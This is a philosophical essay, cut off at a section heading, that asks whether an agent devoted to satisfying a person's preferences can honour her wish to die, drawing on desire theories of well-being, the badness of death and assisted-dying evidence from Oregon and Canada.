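# Can an agent that satisfies preferences honour a person's wish to die?

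## The question and the terms it needs

Many philosophers and economists hold that what is good for a person is getting what she wants. Many agents, human and artificial, have the job of finding out what someone wants and bringing it about. A sincere wish to die is a problem for both the theory and the job.

A reader who is having thoughts of suicide can contact a crisis line by phone, text or chat, free and in confidence. Find A Helpline (findahelpline.com) lists crisis lines by country.

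Suppose an agent exists only to give one person, Ruth, what she prefers, and has done this well for some years. Then Ruth calmly says that she wants to be permanently dead. She repeats this the week after and again a month later, in much the same words. The case leaves out Ruth's age, health and reasons, and much of the dispute is about which of these would change the answer.

After an agent acts on almost any other preference, Ruth is still there to correct it. If it rents her the wrong flat, she can complain and it can find her another. These corrections matter because people misjudge what they will like and agents misread what people tell them. Once Ruth is dead, she can't correct either mistake. Her death also ends nearly everything else the agent was doing for her, since most of what a person can want requires being alive.

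Refusal is also hard to justify. An agent that sets the wish aside replaces Ruth's view of her own good with its own, on the matter that concerns her most, and its purpose gives it no reason to do that. To overrule her here, it needs a reason that does not also let it overrule her about her job or her marriage. There are three possible reasons, and each needs different evidence. Perhaps she does not really want to die, or will not want to for long. Perhaps she does want to, but death would be bad for her. Or perhaps no agent should bring about such a death, whatever she wants.

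### Desires and preferences

Chris Heathwood's *The Problem of Defective Desires* (2005) treats a desire as an attitude to a proposition. To want rain is to want it to be true that it is raining, and the desire is satisfied if it is raining. The person need not feel satisfied. Heathwood's later survey, *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, states that on standard versions of the theory she need not even know that she has got what she wanted. This matters for Ruth because she could not feel satisfied once she was dead.

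A preference is comparative, so a person can prefer tea to coffee while caring little for either. Similarly, someone may prefer death to a life of unrelieved pain without having any liking for death, and she may readily choose the same life if the pain is brought under control. An agent that has heard Ruth rank two options does not yet know how she would rank a third. The philosopher Richard Brandt made a related point in 1975, in a passage reproduced in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Suicide*. He wrote that a person contemplating suicide is choosing among future courses of her life, one that ends soon and several that end later.

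Desires can also be basic or instrumental. A basic desire is for something for its own sake, while an instrumental desire is for something only because it leads to something else. In Heathwood's example of an instrumental desire, a woman wants snow in the mountains only because she has planned a skiing trip. The snow falls, but she has had to cancel the trip, so getting what she wanted does her no good. This is why desire theorists generally count only basic desires. If Ruth wants death only because it would stop something, the desire that counts is her desire for that thing to stop.

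The word "want" is also ambiguous. In *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, Heathwood distinguishes being disposed to try to get a thing from being genuinely attracted to it. An agent that infers Ruth's wants from her conduct learns about her dispositions, but her conduct may not show whether she is genuinely attracted to the thing.

### Three uses of preferences

People appeal to preferences for three purposes, and an argument that succeeds for one of them can fail for the others.

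One purpose is to explain what is good for someone. On the desire theory of well-being, a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants. The economist John Harsanyi called a strong form of this idea preference autonomy: in deciding what is good or bad for an individual, "the ultimate criterion can only be his own wants and his own preferences". Álvaro de Vita, in *Individual preferences and social justice*, finds this disturbing. If Harsanyi is right, an agent that suspects Ruth's wish is bad for her can support that suspicion only by appealing to the other things Ruth wants, now and later.

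Preference utilitarianism answers a different question, which is how to act. It holds that the right act is the one that best satisfies the preferences of everyone it affects. R. M. Hare set out a version in 1981, and Peter Singer defended one for much of his career. Harsanyi (1998), in *A preference-based theory of well-being and a rule-utilitarian theory of morality*, kept the two questions apart by distinguishing between living well from one's own point of view and living well from a moral point of view. For a preference utilitarian, Ruth's wish counts alongside her other preferences and those of the people who would lose her. Singer thought killing a person was so grave because it thwarts many of her most central preferences, and a wish to die does not by itself cancel the others.

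The two theories differ more than they may seem to. Heathwood discusses the philosopher Fred Feldman's example of a terrorist who hates children, devotes his life to making them suffer, and succeeds. The desire theory implies that this man's life goes well for him, but not that his life is a good thing, or that anyone should help him or even let him carry on. Heathwood also holds that a benefit to a person gives *that person* a reason to pursue it, but he doubts that the benefit alone gives everyone else a reason. So even if the desire theory showed that death would be good for Ruth, the agent might have no reason to bring it about.

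Finally, an agent can follow preferences as a working rule, without any view about what makes a life good. Whoever made the rule may simply think people tend to know their own interests better than their helpers do. Economists have disagreed about how preferences relate to welfare. A. C. Pigou, writing in 1920, thought welfare consists of states of consciousness, and he used people's desires, measured in money, as an indirect sign of these. Later welfare economists took the satisfaction of preferences to be welfare itself.

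Whether an agent follows Pigou or his successors affects how it should treat what Ruth has said. If her preferences are signs of her good, her wish is evidence that could be misleading. The agent can reasonably rely on her preferences from day to day and still doubt them when they are extreme and a mistake would be irreparable. If her preferences constitute her good, the agent can still ask whether it has understood her and whether the wish fits with the other things she wants, but it cannot ask whether what she wants on the whole is good for her.

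### What it is to honour a wish

"Honour" is just as ambiguous. In its weakest sense, an agent honours Ruth's wish if it counts the wish as a reason when deciding what to do. This rules out ignoring her or changing the subject, but it doesn't require her death. An agent that treats the wish as the most serious thing Ruth has ever told it may respond by finding out what has become unbearable, getting her medical help, and bringing in a friend she trusts.

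A stronger sense is to refrain from preventing the death. Libertarians about suicide claim a right to this kind of noninterference. The right does not rule out pleading with Ruth, arguing for the value of going on, or urging her to see a counsellor. These appeal to her reason without coercing anyone, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy they need little justification. The dispute is over restraint, compulsory medication, deception and confinement. Those who defend such measures usually appeal to paternalism, which is interference with a person for her own good. According to *From Paternalism to Suicide Prevention* (Blog of the APA, 2025), suicide prevention looks like a strong case for paternalism because suicide often deprives the person of a longer and better life, and because there is often reason to suspect that impulse, present suffering or an affective disorder has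 impaired her judgement.

In the strongest sense, honouring the wish means bringing about the death. A right to this would be a claim right, which may oblige somebody else to help. Anyone with a claim right to help also has a right against interference, but a right against interference does not imply a right to help. The agent could have a duty not to confine Ruth but no duty to assist her. Ordinary helpers can rely on that difference to justify not helping, because doing nothing is their default. An agent whose whole purpose is to bring about what Ruth prefers can rely on it less easily, because it needs a reason for holding back too.

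A verdict on Ruth's own choice also does not settle what anyone else should do. There are four separate questions: whether a suicide is morally permissible, whether it is rational, whether other people should try to prevent it, and whether the state should. Someone may think suicide is permissible in some circumstances and still favour stepping in, for instance because the suicidal person is not thinking clearly.

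### Whether death is bad for the person who dies

The Greek philosopher Epicurus (341–270 BC) held that death is nothing to us. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Death* (2002) reconstructs his argument roughly as follows. Only experiences are good or bad in themselves, and anything else is good or bad only through the experiences it causes. Death is not an experience, and it causes the dead person no experiences, because she no longer exists once it has come. Her death is therefore neither good nor bad for her. This conclusion applies to being dead but not to dying, which can hurt. Readers usually take the argument as a remedy for the fear of death, but it counts equally against the hope that death will bring relief. If Epicurus is right, being dead benefits no one, because a dead person no longer exists to feel relief.

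The usual reply is the deprivation account, on which death is bad for a person because of the good it takes away. *Death* illustrates it with Hilda, who dies painlessly at 25. Had she lived, she would have had 25 prosperous years and then five hard ones. Her death is bad for her because her life as a whole contains much less good than it would have, even counting the hard years. Thomas Nagel pointed out in a 1970 essay that Epicurus had overlooked this kind of harm. Something can be bad for a person because it keeps good from her, even if it causes her no bad experience. A person who lies unconscious through a joyful occasion has missed something, whether or not she ever minds. Epicurus can ask *when* Hilda is worse off, and there may be no answer. In *What is your life worth?*, John Broome (2008) accepts this but denies that anything follows from it. He holds that death may harm a person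 even though it harms her at no time.

According to *Death's Distinctive Harm*, the deprivation view is now the consensus about the nature of death's harm. But Alex Voorhoeve (2018) defends an Epicurean position in *Epicurus on Pleasure, a Complete Life, and Death*, and Daniel Rubio (2021) argues that the deprivation view and its main rivals are all flawed.

A desire theorist can adopt the deprivation account by counting satisfied desires among the goods that death takes away. On this account, death is better for a person than living on if the years ahead would have held far more bad than good. That judgment depends on a forecast of those years, so an agent should be slow to take Ruth's forecast as settled. Brandt observed that depression impairs the ability to make such forecasts, because a depressed person estimates probabilities poorly and fixes on present suffering at the expense of goods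 that may still come.

### Suicide, assisted dying and refusal of treatment

We cannot tell from Ruth's words which act she has in mind, if any. On a common philosophical definition, a person's behaviour is suicidal if she believes that it will hasten her death and intends to die by it. The intention distinguishes suicide from risk-taking. A skydiver who dies on a jump risked her life but did not intend to die. Some cases are harder to classify. A soldier who gives his life to save his comrades foresees his death, but philosophers disagree about whether he also intends it.

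Assisted dying is lawful medical help to die, given at the person's request, whether the doctor or the patient performs the last act. It often meets the definition of suicide just given. Advocacy groups and professional bodies have nonetheless largely replaced "assisted suicide" with "assisted dying" in public debate, presumably because the word "suicide" carries so much blame. The separate term is also useful because it distinguishes a doctor's lawful help from help that a friend or a machine might give on its own judgement.

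A patient who refuses treatment, or asks her doctors to stop it, declines something that other people would do to her body, and her illness takes its course. She may foresee her death without intending it, perhaps because she has had enough of the treatment but would be delighted to live without it. Another patient may refuse the same treatment in order to die, and on the definition above her refusal is suicidal. An observer who sees only the two refusals cannot tell which patient intends to die. In both cases others need only leave the patient untreated, whereas assisted dying requires somebody to provide the help.

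## Wanting what is bad for oneself

People often want things that are bad for them. If Ruth's wish to die is a want of this kind, an agent that aims at her good has a reason not to honour it. But it is hard to see how a desire theorist could agree, since on the desire theory of well-being, getting what she wants is what makes her life go well.

Heathwood defends a very simple version of the theory, which consists of three theses:

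1. Every satisfaction of a basic desire is good in itself for the person who has the desire, and every frustration of a basic desire is bad in itself for her.
2. A satisfaction is as good as the desire is strong, and a frustration is as bad as the desire is strong.
3. The value of a life for the person living it, or of any stretch of that life, is the sum of the values of the satisfactions and frustrations in it.

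The relevant desires are the ones she actually has, whatever they are for. Heathwood adds only that she must still want the thing when she gets it.

### The objection from defective desires

Call a desire defective if satisfying it does not make the person better off. Many philosophers think such desires refute the simple theory, and James Griffin calls the objection "overwhelming". The argument has two premises:

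1. There are defective desires.
2. If the simple desire theory is true, there are no defective desires.

It follows that the theory is false. The second premise seems to follow directly from the first thesis, that every satisfaction is good for the person who gets it.

Critics describe many kinds of desire that might support the first premise. Some desires are ill-informed, like that of a thirsty man who wants to drink from a river he does not know is polluted. Others are irrational, like the desire to avoid the dentist when one knows one needs to go. Others are aroused by advertising, and Heathwood imagines a man who has watched too many late-night infomercials and now wants nothing more than a vacuum device for cutting hair. Critics also point to base desires, poorly cultivated ones (such as a desire for Muzak in someone who could have learned to love Mozart) and pointless ones. John Rawls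 described a man who wants only to count the blades of grass in parks and on lawns.

Heathwood replies that "bad for her" can mean two things. Something is bad *in itself* for a person if adding it to her life, with everything else unchanged, would make that life worse for her. It is bad *all things considered* if her life would go worse with it than without it, counting everything it causes and prevents.

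Suppose the thirsty man's desire to drink has strength 6, and the sickness would frustrate other desires of his with a combined strength of 20. If he drinks, the total is 6 − 20 = −14. If he doesn't, he stays thirsty for a while and the total is −6. Not drinking is better for him by 8, so the simple theory itself implies that, for his own good, he should leave the river alone. (These invented numbers only show how the theory adds up. They are not a way of weighing anybody's actual life.)

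To test whether the drink was good for the man in any way, Heathwood suggests comparing the two futures only up to a few minutes after the choice, before the sickness begins. In one he has had a drink he badly wanted, and in the other his throat is parched. Over those few minutes, the future with the drink is plainly better.

The argument therefore fails on either sense of "bad". If a defective desire is one whose satisfaction is bad all things considered, many desires are defective, but the theory allows for this, so the second premise is false. If a defective desire is one whose satisfaction does no good even in itself, the second premise is true, but the thirsty man's desire is not an example, and the critic needs a better one to support the first premise.

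Many desire theorists deal with ill-informed desires differently, by counting only what a person would want if she were fully informed. In *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, Heathwood points out that his own reply does not require guessing how information would change anyone's desires. A man who learns he is allergic to cherries might go on craving cherry pie, and the pie would still be bad for him overall.

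An agent that fetched the river water because the man asked for it would be following his request, not the desire theory. It would be more sensible to tell him about the river. The same distinction allows a desire theorist to hold that death would be bad for Ruth all things considered, even if she wants it for its own sake. But if her other desires did not outweigh the wish, the theorist could not object that death is simply a bad thing to want.

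### Desires that seem bad in themselves

For this reason the rest of Heathwood's list matters more than the river. The dentist is an easy case, because toothache frustrates more desires than drilling does. The hair-cutting gadget is a harder one. Often its buyer will have lost interest by the time it arrives, so he gets no benefit from having it. Or he may have spent money he needed for other things. But if he can afford it and is still delighted with it a year later, Heathwood thinks it has done him good, even though an advertiser gave him the desire.

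Mariqueo-Russell (2019), in *The problems of defective desires, dead sea apples, and intrinsically quirky desires*, accepts Heathwood's reply for ill-informed and irrational desires but offers a different account of dead sea apples, which are things we want that disappoint us once we get them. He argues that most desires have several parts, and that when we are disappointed, we have often got only one part of what we wanted and mistaken it for the whole.

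Someone might still object that the buyer never *really* wanted the gadget, or that the desire isn't his own. Heathwood can make sense of this only as a claim that the desire conflicts with many of the man's other desires. If it does, satisfying it may well be bad for him all things considered. People say similar things about a wish to die that comes with depression. On Heathwood's account, the illness that produced the wish would not discredit it, but a conflict with the person's other desires might.

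Heathwood defends the theory's verdict on the grass-counter without apology. He argues that we measure lives on several scales, including virtue, dignity and achievement, and that the grass-counter's life scores badly on some of them, but that welfare is a separate scale. We could easily harm the man by refusing to let him count. This reply is less persuasive than the one about the river, where the theory's verdict matched what everyone already accepted. Here Heathwood has to explain why a common verdict is really about something other than welfare. In *Desire and the Human Good*, Kraut thinks desire theories accept people's existing desires too readily, and that a successful theory of the good must include some way of judging whether a desire is worth fulfilling.

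Heathwood argues only that defective desires do not refute the simple theory. He believes the theory is probably false for another reason. Suppose a person meets a sick stranger on a train and wishes him well, and he later recovers without her ever hearing of it. The theory implies that his recovery benefits her.

### Wanting to be badly off

A person can also want something because it is bad for them. In a case that Heathwood takes from Kraut, a man who feels guilty about past crimes punishes himself by finding an arduous, boring and insignificant job, which makes him miserable, as he intended. If satisfying a desire can ever fail to do a person any good, it surely fails here.

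Heathwood answers that the self-punisher does gain something but must lose more. To be bored is to want to be doing something else, so a boring job involves many frustrated desires. Suppose these frustrations come to −20 and satisfying his wish to be badly off adds 8. The total is −12, so he is badly off even though his wish is satisfied. The satisfaction could not have outweighed the frustrations, because then he would not have been badly off and the wish would not have been satisfied. The river water was bad for the thirsty man only because someone had polluted the river, whereas the self-punisher's wish cannot be satisfied unless he is badly off.

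That works as long as the rest of his life is bad enough. Bradley (2007), in *A paradox for some theories of welfare*, describes a life in which it isn't. Epimenides has two desires. He wants an apple, with strength 5, and does not get one, which gives −5. He also wants his life to go badly, with strength 10. If this second desire is satisfied, the total is −5 + 10 = +5, so his life goes well and the desire is not satisfied. If it is frustrated, the total is −5 − 10 = −15, so his life goes badly and the desire is satisfied. The simple theory therefore implies that Epimenides' life goes well if and only if it does not.

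Bradley gives him only two desires to keep the arithmetic easy, and any richer life would do as long as its other satisfactions and frustrations nearly balance. With a wish of strength 10, the result depends on the sum of everything else:

| Sum of his other desires | Total if the wish is satisfied | Total if the wish is frustrated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| −30 | −20 | −40 | Badly off, wish satisfied |
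| −5 | +5 | −15 | Contradiction |
| +30 | +40 | +20 | Well off, wish frustrated |

The contradiction arises for any sum from −10 up to just below +10, and a stronger wish widens the range. Someone who wants nothing except to be badly off has a sum of zero, so the contradiction arises for him however strong the wish is.

Whether Epimenides gets what he wants depends on how well off he is, which in turn depends on whether he gets it. Whether Ruth is dead does not depend on her welfare in that way, so a plain wish to be dead produces no paradox. A paradox could arise for her if, out of self-loathing, she wanted death only because she thought it would be bad for her. Her basic desire would then be to be badly off, and an agent that tried to work out her welfare by adding up her desires might get no answer.

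### Ways out of the paradox

Heathwood responds that everybody has this problem, because a similar paradox arises without any assumption about welfare. Imagine someone who wants, with strength 10, to have more frustration than satisfaction, and whose other desires sum to −6, counting satisfaction as positive and frustration as negative. His desire is satisfied if and only if it is not. Perhaps such a desire is impossible, even if it seems to someone that he has it. Heathwood thinks that whatever solves this puzzle about desire will also solve the puzzle for the desire theory.

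Bradley grants that it may be impossible in some circumstances to want one's desires to be mostly frustrated. But wanting one's life to go badly seems perfectly intelligible to him, and he thinks it would seem impossible only to someone who already accepted a theory such as the desire theory. So desire theorists have to deny that people can be in a state of mind that others readily believe exists.

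He also considers several ways to avoid counting the wish to be badly off. A desire theorist could ignore desires for unworthy things, but this wish need not be unworthy. In Bradley's example, Jeff has done some very bad things and, out of a sense of justice, wants his own life to go badly. We might think better of him for it. If Jeff wants this only for the sake of justice, then his basic desire is for justice, and the contradiction arises from that desire instead.

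A smoker who wants to be rid of her craving surely benefits when it goes, which counts against another proposal, to ignore desires about one's own desires. Excluding desires about one's whole life would not help either, because the paradox can also arise from desires about single days. Bradley imagines a life of two days with one desire on each. On Tuesday the person wants Wednesday not to go well, and on Wednesday he wants Tuesday to have gone well. If the Tuesday desire is satisfied, Tuesday goes well, which satisfies the Wednesday desire, so Wednesday goes well and the Tuesday desire is frustrated. If the Tuesday desire is frustrated, Tuesday does not go well, which frustrates the Wednesday desire, so Wednesday does not go well and the Tuesday desire is satisfied.

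Skow (2009), in *Preferentism and the Paradox of Desire*, takes more seriously the idea that nobody can want to be badly off. On one account, to desire something is to be disposed to act so as to bring it about. A person's desire then sorts the ways the world might be into those he wants and those he doesn't, and Epimenides' desire cannot do this consistently. Still, Skow finds it hard to believe that a philosophically educated man in a bar, full of self-loathing, doesn't want a negative level of welfare for its own sake when he announces that he does. The denial would also have to cover desires that aren't strange. If Anna's only desire is that Ben be well off, and Ben's only desire is that Anna be badly off, the simple theory again produces a contradiction.

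Skow's own solution is to let desires be satisfied by degrees. He assumes, to begin with, that there is a limit to how well or badly off a person can be at a moment. Let the limits be +40 and −40, and let W be Epimenides' welfare. His wish to be badly off is fully satisfied (degree 1) at −40, fully frustrated (degree −1) at +40, and in between its degree of satisfaction is −W/40. The simple theory then gives

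W = −5 + 10 × (−W/40),

and the solution is W = −4. The wish is satisfied to degree 0.1 and so contributes 1, which brings the −5 from the missing apple up to −4. Epimenides is slightly badly off, and there is no contradiction.

The solution requires the degree of satisfaction to change smoothly as welfare changes, but it doesn't require the limits of ±40 or the straight line between them. As we imagine Epimenides better and better off, his wish contributes less and less, and at some point the welfare we have imagined equals the sum of his satisfactions and frustrations.

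Skow's proposal has two drawbacks. He still has to say that nobody can have a wish to be badly off that is completely satisfied just below zero and not at all at zero or above, though he doubts that introspection could reveal such a sharp boundary. He also has no general account of partial satisfaction. If a runner wants to finish a marathon in three hours and takes three hours and one minute, Skow suspects that her desire is satisfied to some positive degree, but he cannot say how slow she would have to be before it counted against her. Even so, his proposal seems better than Heathwood's, since it allows that the man in the bar can want what he says he wants.

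Some theorists try to avoid this problem by basing welfare on a person's judgements about what is good for her. Davies (2023), in *A new paradox for well-being subjectivism*, agrees that this removes Bradley's paradox if the judgements must be coherent, since it is incoherent to judge that what is bad for you in itself is, as such, good for you. But he constructs another paradox, in which Pythagoras dreads the number ten and judges it good for him that fewer than ten of his judgements about his own good be satisfied. Exactly nine other such judgements are satisfied. If this one is satisfied too, the total is ten, so it is not satisfied; but if it is not satisfied, the total is only nine, so it is. If the rest of his life is neutral on balance, we cannot say whether his life went well.

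### What hedonists and objective-list theorists say

Hedonists hold that only pleasure is good in itself for a person and only pain is bad in itself. They can explain the river case by the misery of being sick, and the case of Kraut's self-punisher by the misery of his job. On their view, his wish to be miserable matters only through any pleasure he takes in being miserable. Epimenides is not a problem for them either, because the value of a pleasure or a pain does not depend on whether a wish about it has come true.

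The problem with simple hedonism is familiar from Robert Nozick's thought experiment of a machine that gives people whatever experiences they like. Simple hedonism implies that a person on the machine who enjoys climbing a mountain she isn't climbing has as good a life as a real climber with the same experiences, which most people find hard to accept. Feldman has tried to repair hedonism by giving more value to pleasure in something true, but Bradley shows that the paradox then returns. Suppose true pleasures count double. Epimenides has a pain worth −15 and takes pleasure, to degree 10, in the thought that his life is a bad one. If the thought is true, the pleasure is worth 20 and his life comes to +5, so the thought is false. If it is false, the pleasure is worth 10 and his life comes to −5, so it is true.

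Objective-list theorists hold that things such as knowledge, friendship and achievement are good for a person whether or not she wants them. They can explain most directly what is wrong with the grass-counter's life, which contains little of these, and can say that the self-punisher gained nothing by getting his wish. But some of their lists still lead to the paradox. If true belief is on the list, a person who believes that his life is going badly may have a belief that is true if and only if it is false. Bradley makes the same point about achievement, since someone's project might be to have a bad life.

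A more serious problem for objective-list theories is that they may count something as good for a person even if she could never care about it. Peter Railton argued that what is good for someone must be something she would find at least somewhat compelling or attractive if she were rational and aware. An objective-list theorist who rejects this may have to tell Ruth that her life is going well because of her friendships and knowledge, even if neither would ever mean anything to her again. Heathwood thinks the desire theorist does better here. Nearly everyone wants friends and knowledge, which may be why these seem good for everyone, but it is not obvious that they benefit the rare person who has no interest in them.

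Severe depression poses a problem for desire theories of well-being. Tully (2017), in *Depression and the Problem of Absent Desires*, argues that some people with very severe depression no longer have any desires at all. Their lives are going terribly, but they have no desires to be frustrated, so a desire theorist has no ground for saying that they are badly off, or even that their lives can go well or badly. An objective-list theorist can point to what is missing from such a life, and a hedonist can point to any suffering in it. An agent that added up satisfied and frustrated desires would arrive at zero for such a person, who may need help more urgently than anyone else it deals with.

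## Death wanted as a means and death wanted for itself

An agent has to find out what Ruth wants death for before it can weigh that wish against her other desires. If she wants death only to end her pain, her wish is instrumental, like the skier's wish for snow, and on most desire theories satisfying it has no value of its own. If the agent can end the pain in some other way, it gives Ruth everything she wants for its own sake, and she keeps the rest of her life. It should therefore look for other ways to achieve her aim.

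The agent could ask a person in pain who wants to die whether she would still want to if the pain stopped tomorrow. If not, she wants death as a means of ending the pain. If so, she may want it for itself, or she may have another reason, such as shame or loneliness, which the agent also has to ask about. She may not know all her reasons. Heathwood describes a father who badly wants to see A's on his son's report card and might have to think for a while before he could explain why.

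The German philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer believed that people who die by suicide almost always want death as a means. In *The World as Will and Representation* (1818), he argued that such a person wills life and rejects only the conditions he lives in. He concluded that suicide affirms the will to live instead of denying it. One can accept the argument's psychological claim without accepting the large metaphysical system it belongs to.

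Edwin Shneidman, an American psychologist who helped to found the modern study of suicide, came to a similar view from clinical work and from reading suicide notes. In 1993 he coined the word "psychache" for unbearable psychological pain, which may consist of shame, guilt, fear or loneliness. He traced it to frustrated needs, such as the need to belong. He thought that nearly everyone who dies by suicide wants to stop being conscious in order to escape this pain, and that people differ in how much of it they can bear. He therefore advised helpers to ask where it hurts and try to reduce the pain, since even a small reduction may make it bearable. His claim about nearly every suicide is hard to disprove, because almost any distress could pass for psychological pain. But his advice would be sound even if the claim held only for most suicidal people.

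### What people say they want to avoid

Oregon allows terminally ill adults with a prognosis of six months or less to request assisted dying. The Oregon Health Authority's *Oregon Death with Dignity Act 2025 Data Summary* (2026) lists the end-of-life concerns of the 400 people who died under the law in 2025, many of whom had more than one concern.

| Concern | Share of the 400 people |
|---|---|
| Losing autonomy | 89.0% |
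| Being less able to do the things that make life enjoyable | 89.0% |
| Loss of dignity | 65.0% |
| Losing control of bodily functions | 53.0% |
| Being a burden on family, friends or caregivers | 39.8% |
| Inadequate pain control, or concern about it | 37.0% |
| Financial implications of treatment | 6.0% |

Pain ranks near the bottom, although 92% of these people were in hospice care, which may have controlled their pain. An agent that offered Ruth only better pain relief could easily miss what was troubling her.

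The list has no category for someone who simply wants not to exist. Every concern on it is about something a person might lose or have to endure, so the answers would suggest that people want death as a means even if some wanted it for itself. The wording of such lists also affects the results. *Request for and practice of assisted suicide*, a survey of members of the German Association for Palliative Medicine, again found loss of autonomy and dignity among the most common reasons. But inadequate pain control appears almost three times as often in Canadian figures as in the German ones, and differences in the answers on offer may explain part of the gap. The German doctors and nurses gave somewhat different reasons when they could answer in their own words, including patients' fear of what might happen later.

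*A bioethical perspective on the meanings behind a wish to hasten death* (Borges, Hernández-Marrero and Martins Pereira, 2024) reviews 26 qualitative studies of patients near the end of life, their families and the staff who cared for them. It adopts an international definition of the wish to hasten death as a reaction to suffering by a patient who sees no other way out. Some of the studies found that the wish expressed more than a preference for death. Seven American patients with advanced cancer used it to express nine things, including a will to live, a desire to spare their families and a fear of being abandoned. Among 18 Norwegian cancer patients, fear of future pain was a more common motive than present pain. Twelve German hospital patients wanted their carers to listen to and respect the wish, but did not expect them to treat it as an order to hasten death. An agent that treats every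 stated preference as an instruction would misunderstand patients like these.

An earlier review, *What Lies behind the Wish to Hasten Death?* (Monforte-Royo, Villavicencio-Chávez and colleagues, 2012), combined seven studies of 155 patients and identified six themes. One of them, "the desire to live but not in this way", is very close to Schopenhauer's claim. Another was control, since some patients valued having a way out in case things became unbearable. The Oregon figures are consistent with this. Of the 637 people who completed the legal process in 2025, at least 100 later died of other causes. Some may have become too ill to go ahead, but others may have wanted the option more than death.

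Finding out what someone hopes to achieve by dying does not guarantee that there is another way to achieve it. Borges and colleagues include a French study of 783 requests to hasten death, 476 from patients and the rest from relatives and nursing staff. Those who made the requests usually kept to them despite appropriate palliative care. We can learn only so much about Ruth from this evidence, because both reviews cover people with serious physical illness and the later one leaves out studies of adults with mental disorders. If Ruth is physically healthy, Shneidman's work is closer to her case.

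### Attraction and aversion

Most of the reasons in these studies concern things people want to escape. On the simple desire theory, wanting to escape pain is wanting to be without it, so escaping it satisfies a desire and benefits the person. Pallies (2022) argues in *Attraction, Aversion, and Asymmetrical Desires* that this is a mistake.

Imagine a man who dreads being covered in ants and would love to appear on television. If someone spills a bucket of ants on him, that is very bad for him, but an ordinary day without ants leaves him hardly better off than a man who has never cared about them. A television interview would be very good for him, but an ordinary day without one leaves him hardly worse off than someone who has no interest in television.

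Pallies puts rough numbers on this. Satisfying the wish about ants adds 1 and frustrating it subtracts 5, while satisfying the wish about television adds 5 and frustrating it subtracts 1. The simple theory cannot produce these figures, because it implies that the stronger wish is both better to satisfy and worse to frustrate, whereas here the wish that is better to satisfy is less bad to frustrate. And if avoiding ants were a large benefit, we could improve our lives by learning to dread disasters that never happen.

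Pallies concludes that "desire" covers two attitudes. When we are attracted to something, getting it is good for us, but missing it is not bad in itself. When we are averse to something, getting it is bad for us, but escaping it is not good in itself. Most desires mix the two.

Kelley reaches the same view of harm with a different argument in *What Should the Desire Theorist Say About Ill-Being?* Desire theorists often agree with Railton that nothing is good for a person unless she could find it attractive. Kelley argues that they should also accept that nothing is bad in itself for a person unless she has a negative attitude towards it. He imagines Jason, who has always wanted to be an architect and will never become one. If Jason is at peace with this, he has missed a benefit but not suffered a harm.

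The philosopher Wayne Sumner objects that desire and aversion are a single attitude, because being averse to rain is the same as wanting it not to rain. Kelley replies that someone who lives where it rains nearly every day may want a dry afternoon for a picnic without being averse to rain. The two attitudes also lead to different feelings when things go well. When Adam arrives on time, you are delighted if you wanted him to be on time, but relieved if you were averse to his being late.

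This changes how an agent should count Ruth's wish. On the simple theory, satisfying a stronger wish to escape is more valuable, so the worse her pain is, the better her death appears to be for her. If Pallies and Kelley are right, ending the pain removes a harm but adds no good. Treating the pain removes the same harm and leaves her alive to get the things she is attracted to, or will be attracted to once the pain is gone. So if treatment works, it is better for her than death as long as the rest of her life holds more to attract her than to repel her. But Pallies and Kelley do not show that death could never be the less bad outcome, because removing a harm still leaves someone less badly off than if the harm continued.

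The distinction also helps with the loss of enjoyable activities, one of the two most common concerns in Oregon. A woman who can no longer garden misses something that attracted her, and death cannot give it back. Death would end any distress she feels about the loss, but raised garden beds or a new interest might end it too.

If attraction and aversion are separate attitudes, a person could have both towards the same thing. Shelly Kagan counts this against the distinction, because the same thing would then be both good and bad for that person. Pallies accepts this, and gives the example of a long drive with an old friend you no longer have much to say to. Wishes to die are often mixed in this way. Shneidman thought that suicidal people typically want to die and to be rescued at the same time. An agent that recorded only which outcome Ruth ranked higher would miss that her feelings were mixed.

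Some people who ask to die may not be attracted to death. Nearly 40% of the people in the Oregon figures were concerned about being a burden, and someone with this concern may decide to die because she thinks she ought to, even though death doesn't appeal to her. Heathwood discusses a much smaller sacrifice, in which you let a friend have the last slice of pizza because it seems the decent thing to do. You get the outcome you chose, but you act against your own interest because eating the slice yourself was what appealed to you. By the same reasoning, someone who wants to die purely out of duty gains nothing from having the wish satisfied. Not all unselfish wishes are like this, because someone who loves her family can be drawn to what is good for the family. A patient may also overestimate how much of a burden she is, or underestimate what she means to others. With her permission, the agent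 could ask them.

### Conditions that other people could change

Sometimes a person wants to die to escape something that other people could put right. One terminally ill patient interviewed for *What a wish to die can mean* said they wanted to die because they feared not being treated properly. Others said they would rather die than face a long period of dependence, hospital routines and impersonal care.

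The best-known cases come from Canada. Since 2021, Canadian law has allowed assisted dying for some adults who are not close to death but have a grievous and irremediable medical condition, which may be a disability. Poverty does not qualify anyone, but it can make a qualifying condition much harder to live with. In April 2022, CTV News reported that a 51-year-old Ontario woman with severe chemical sensitivities, whom it called Sophia, had an assisted death after failing to find affordable housing free of tobacco smoke and cleaning products. Doctors had written to government officials on her behalf.

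In October of the same year, CityNews reported that Amir Farsoud, an Ontario man with severe back pain, had applied for assisted dying because he was afraid of becoming homeless. He said he did not want to die. After the report, strangers raised more than 60,000 Canadian dollars for him. His back was no better, but he could now afford somewhere to live, and he no longer wanted to go ahead.

A few news reports cannot show how common such cases are. But Farsoud's case shows how much a third option can matter, since he preferred death to homelessness but would rather have had a secure home than either.

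Disability-rights advocates object that a choice between death and inadequate support is not free when the state could provide the support. They also object to making disability a ground for assisted dying. If a poor person without a disability wants to die, others will probably try to stop her, while a poor person with a disability may qualify for help to die. The advocates think this difference implies that disabled lives are worth less. Three United Nations human-rights experts criticised the Canadian proposals on similar grounds in January 2021, and warned that people may feel a subtle pressure to die when services are lacking.

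The main reply is that refusing the person's request does not improve her conditions. In *Choosing Death in Unjust Conditions* (2023), Kayla Wiebe and Amy Mullin argue that people in unjust circumstances can still make autonomous choices, and that if society is not going to improve those circumstances soon, refusal leaves them to suffer with one fewer option. A doctor who has tried and failed to get her patient a flat can reasonably say this, but it is a poor defence for a government that could have provided the flat. Critics may also worry that granting such requests makes governments less likely to spend money on support, though that prediction would need evidence.

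How a preference-satisfying agent should respond depends largely on what it can do. If Ruth wants to die because she is about to lose her home, and the agent could find her another, it has no excuse for treating her death as what she wants. If it can't, it can still help her apply for housing, put her in touch with people with more influence, and make sure they know what she is asking for.

### Two objections

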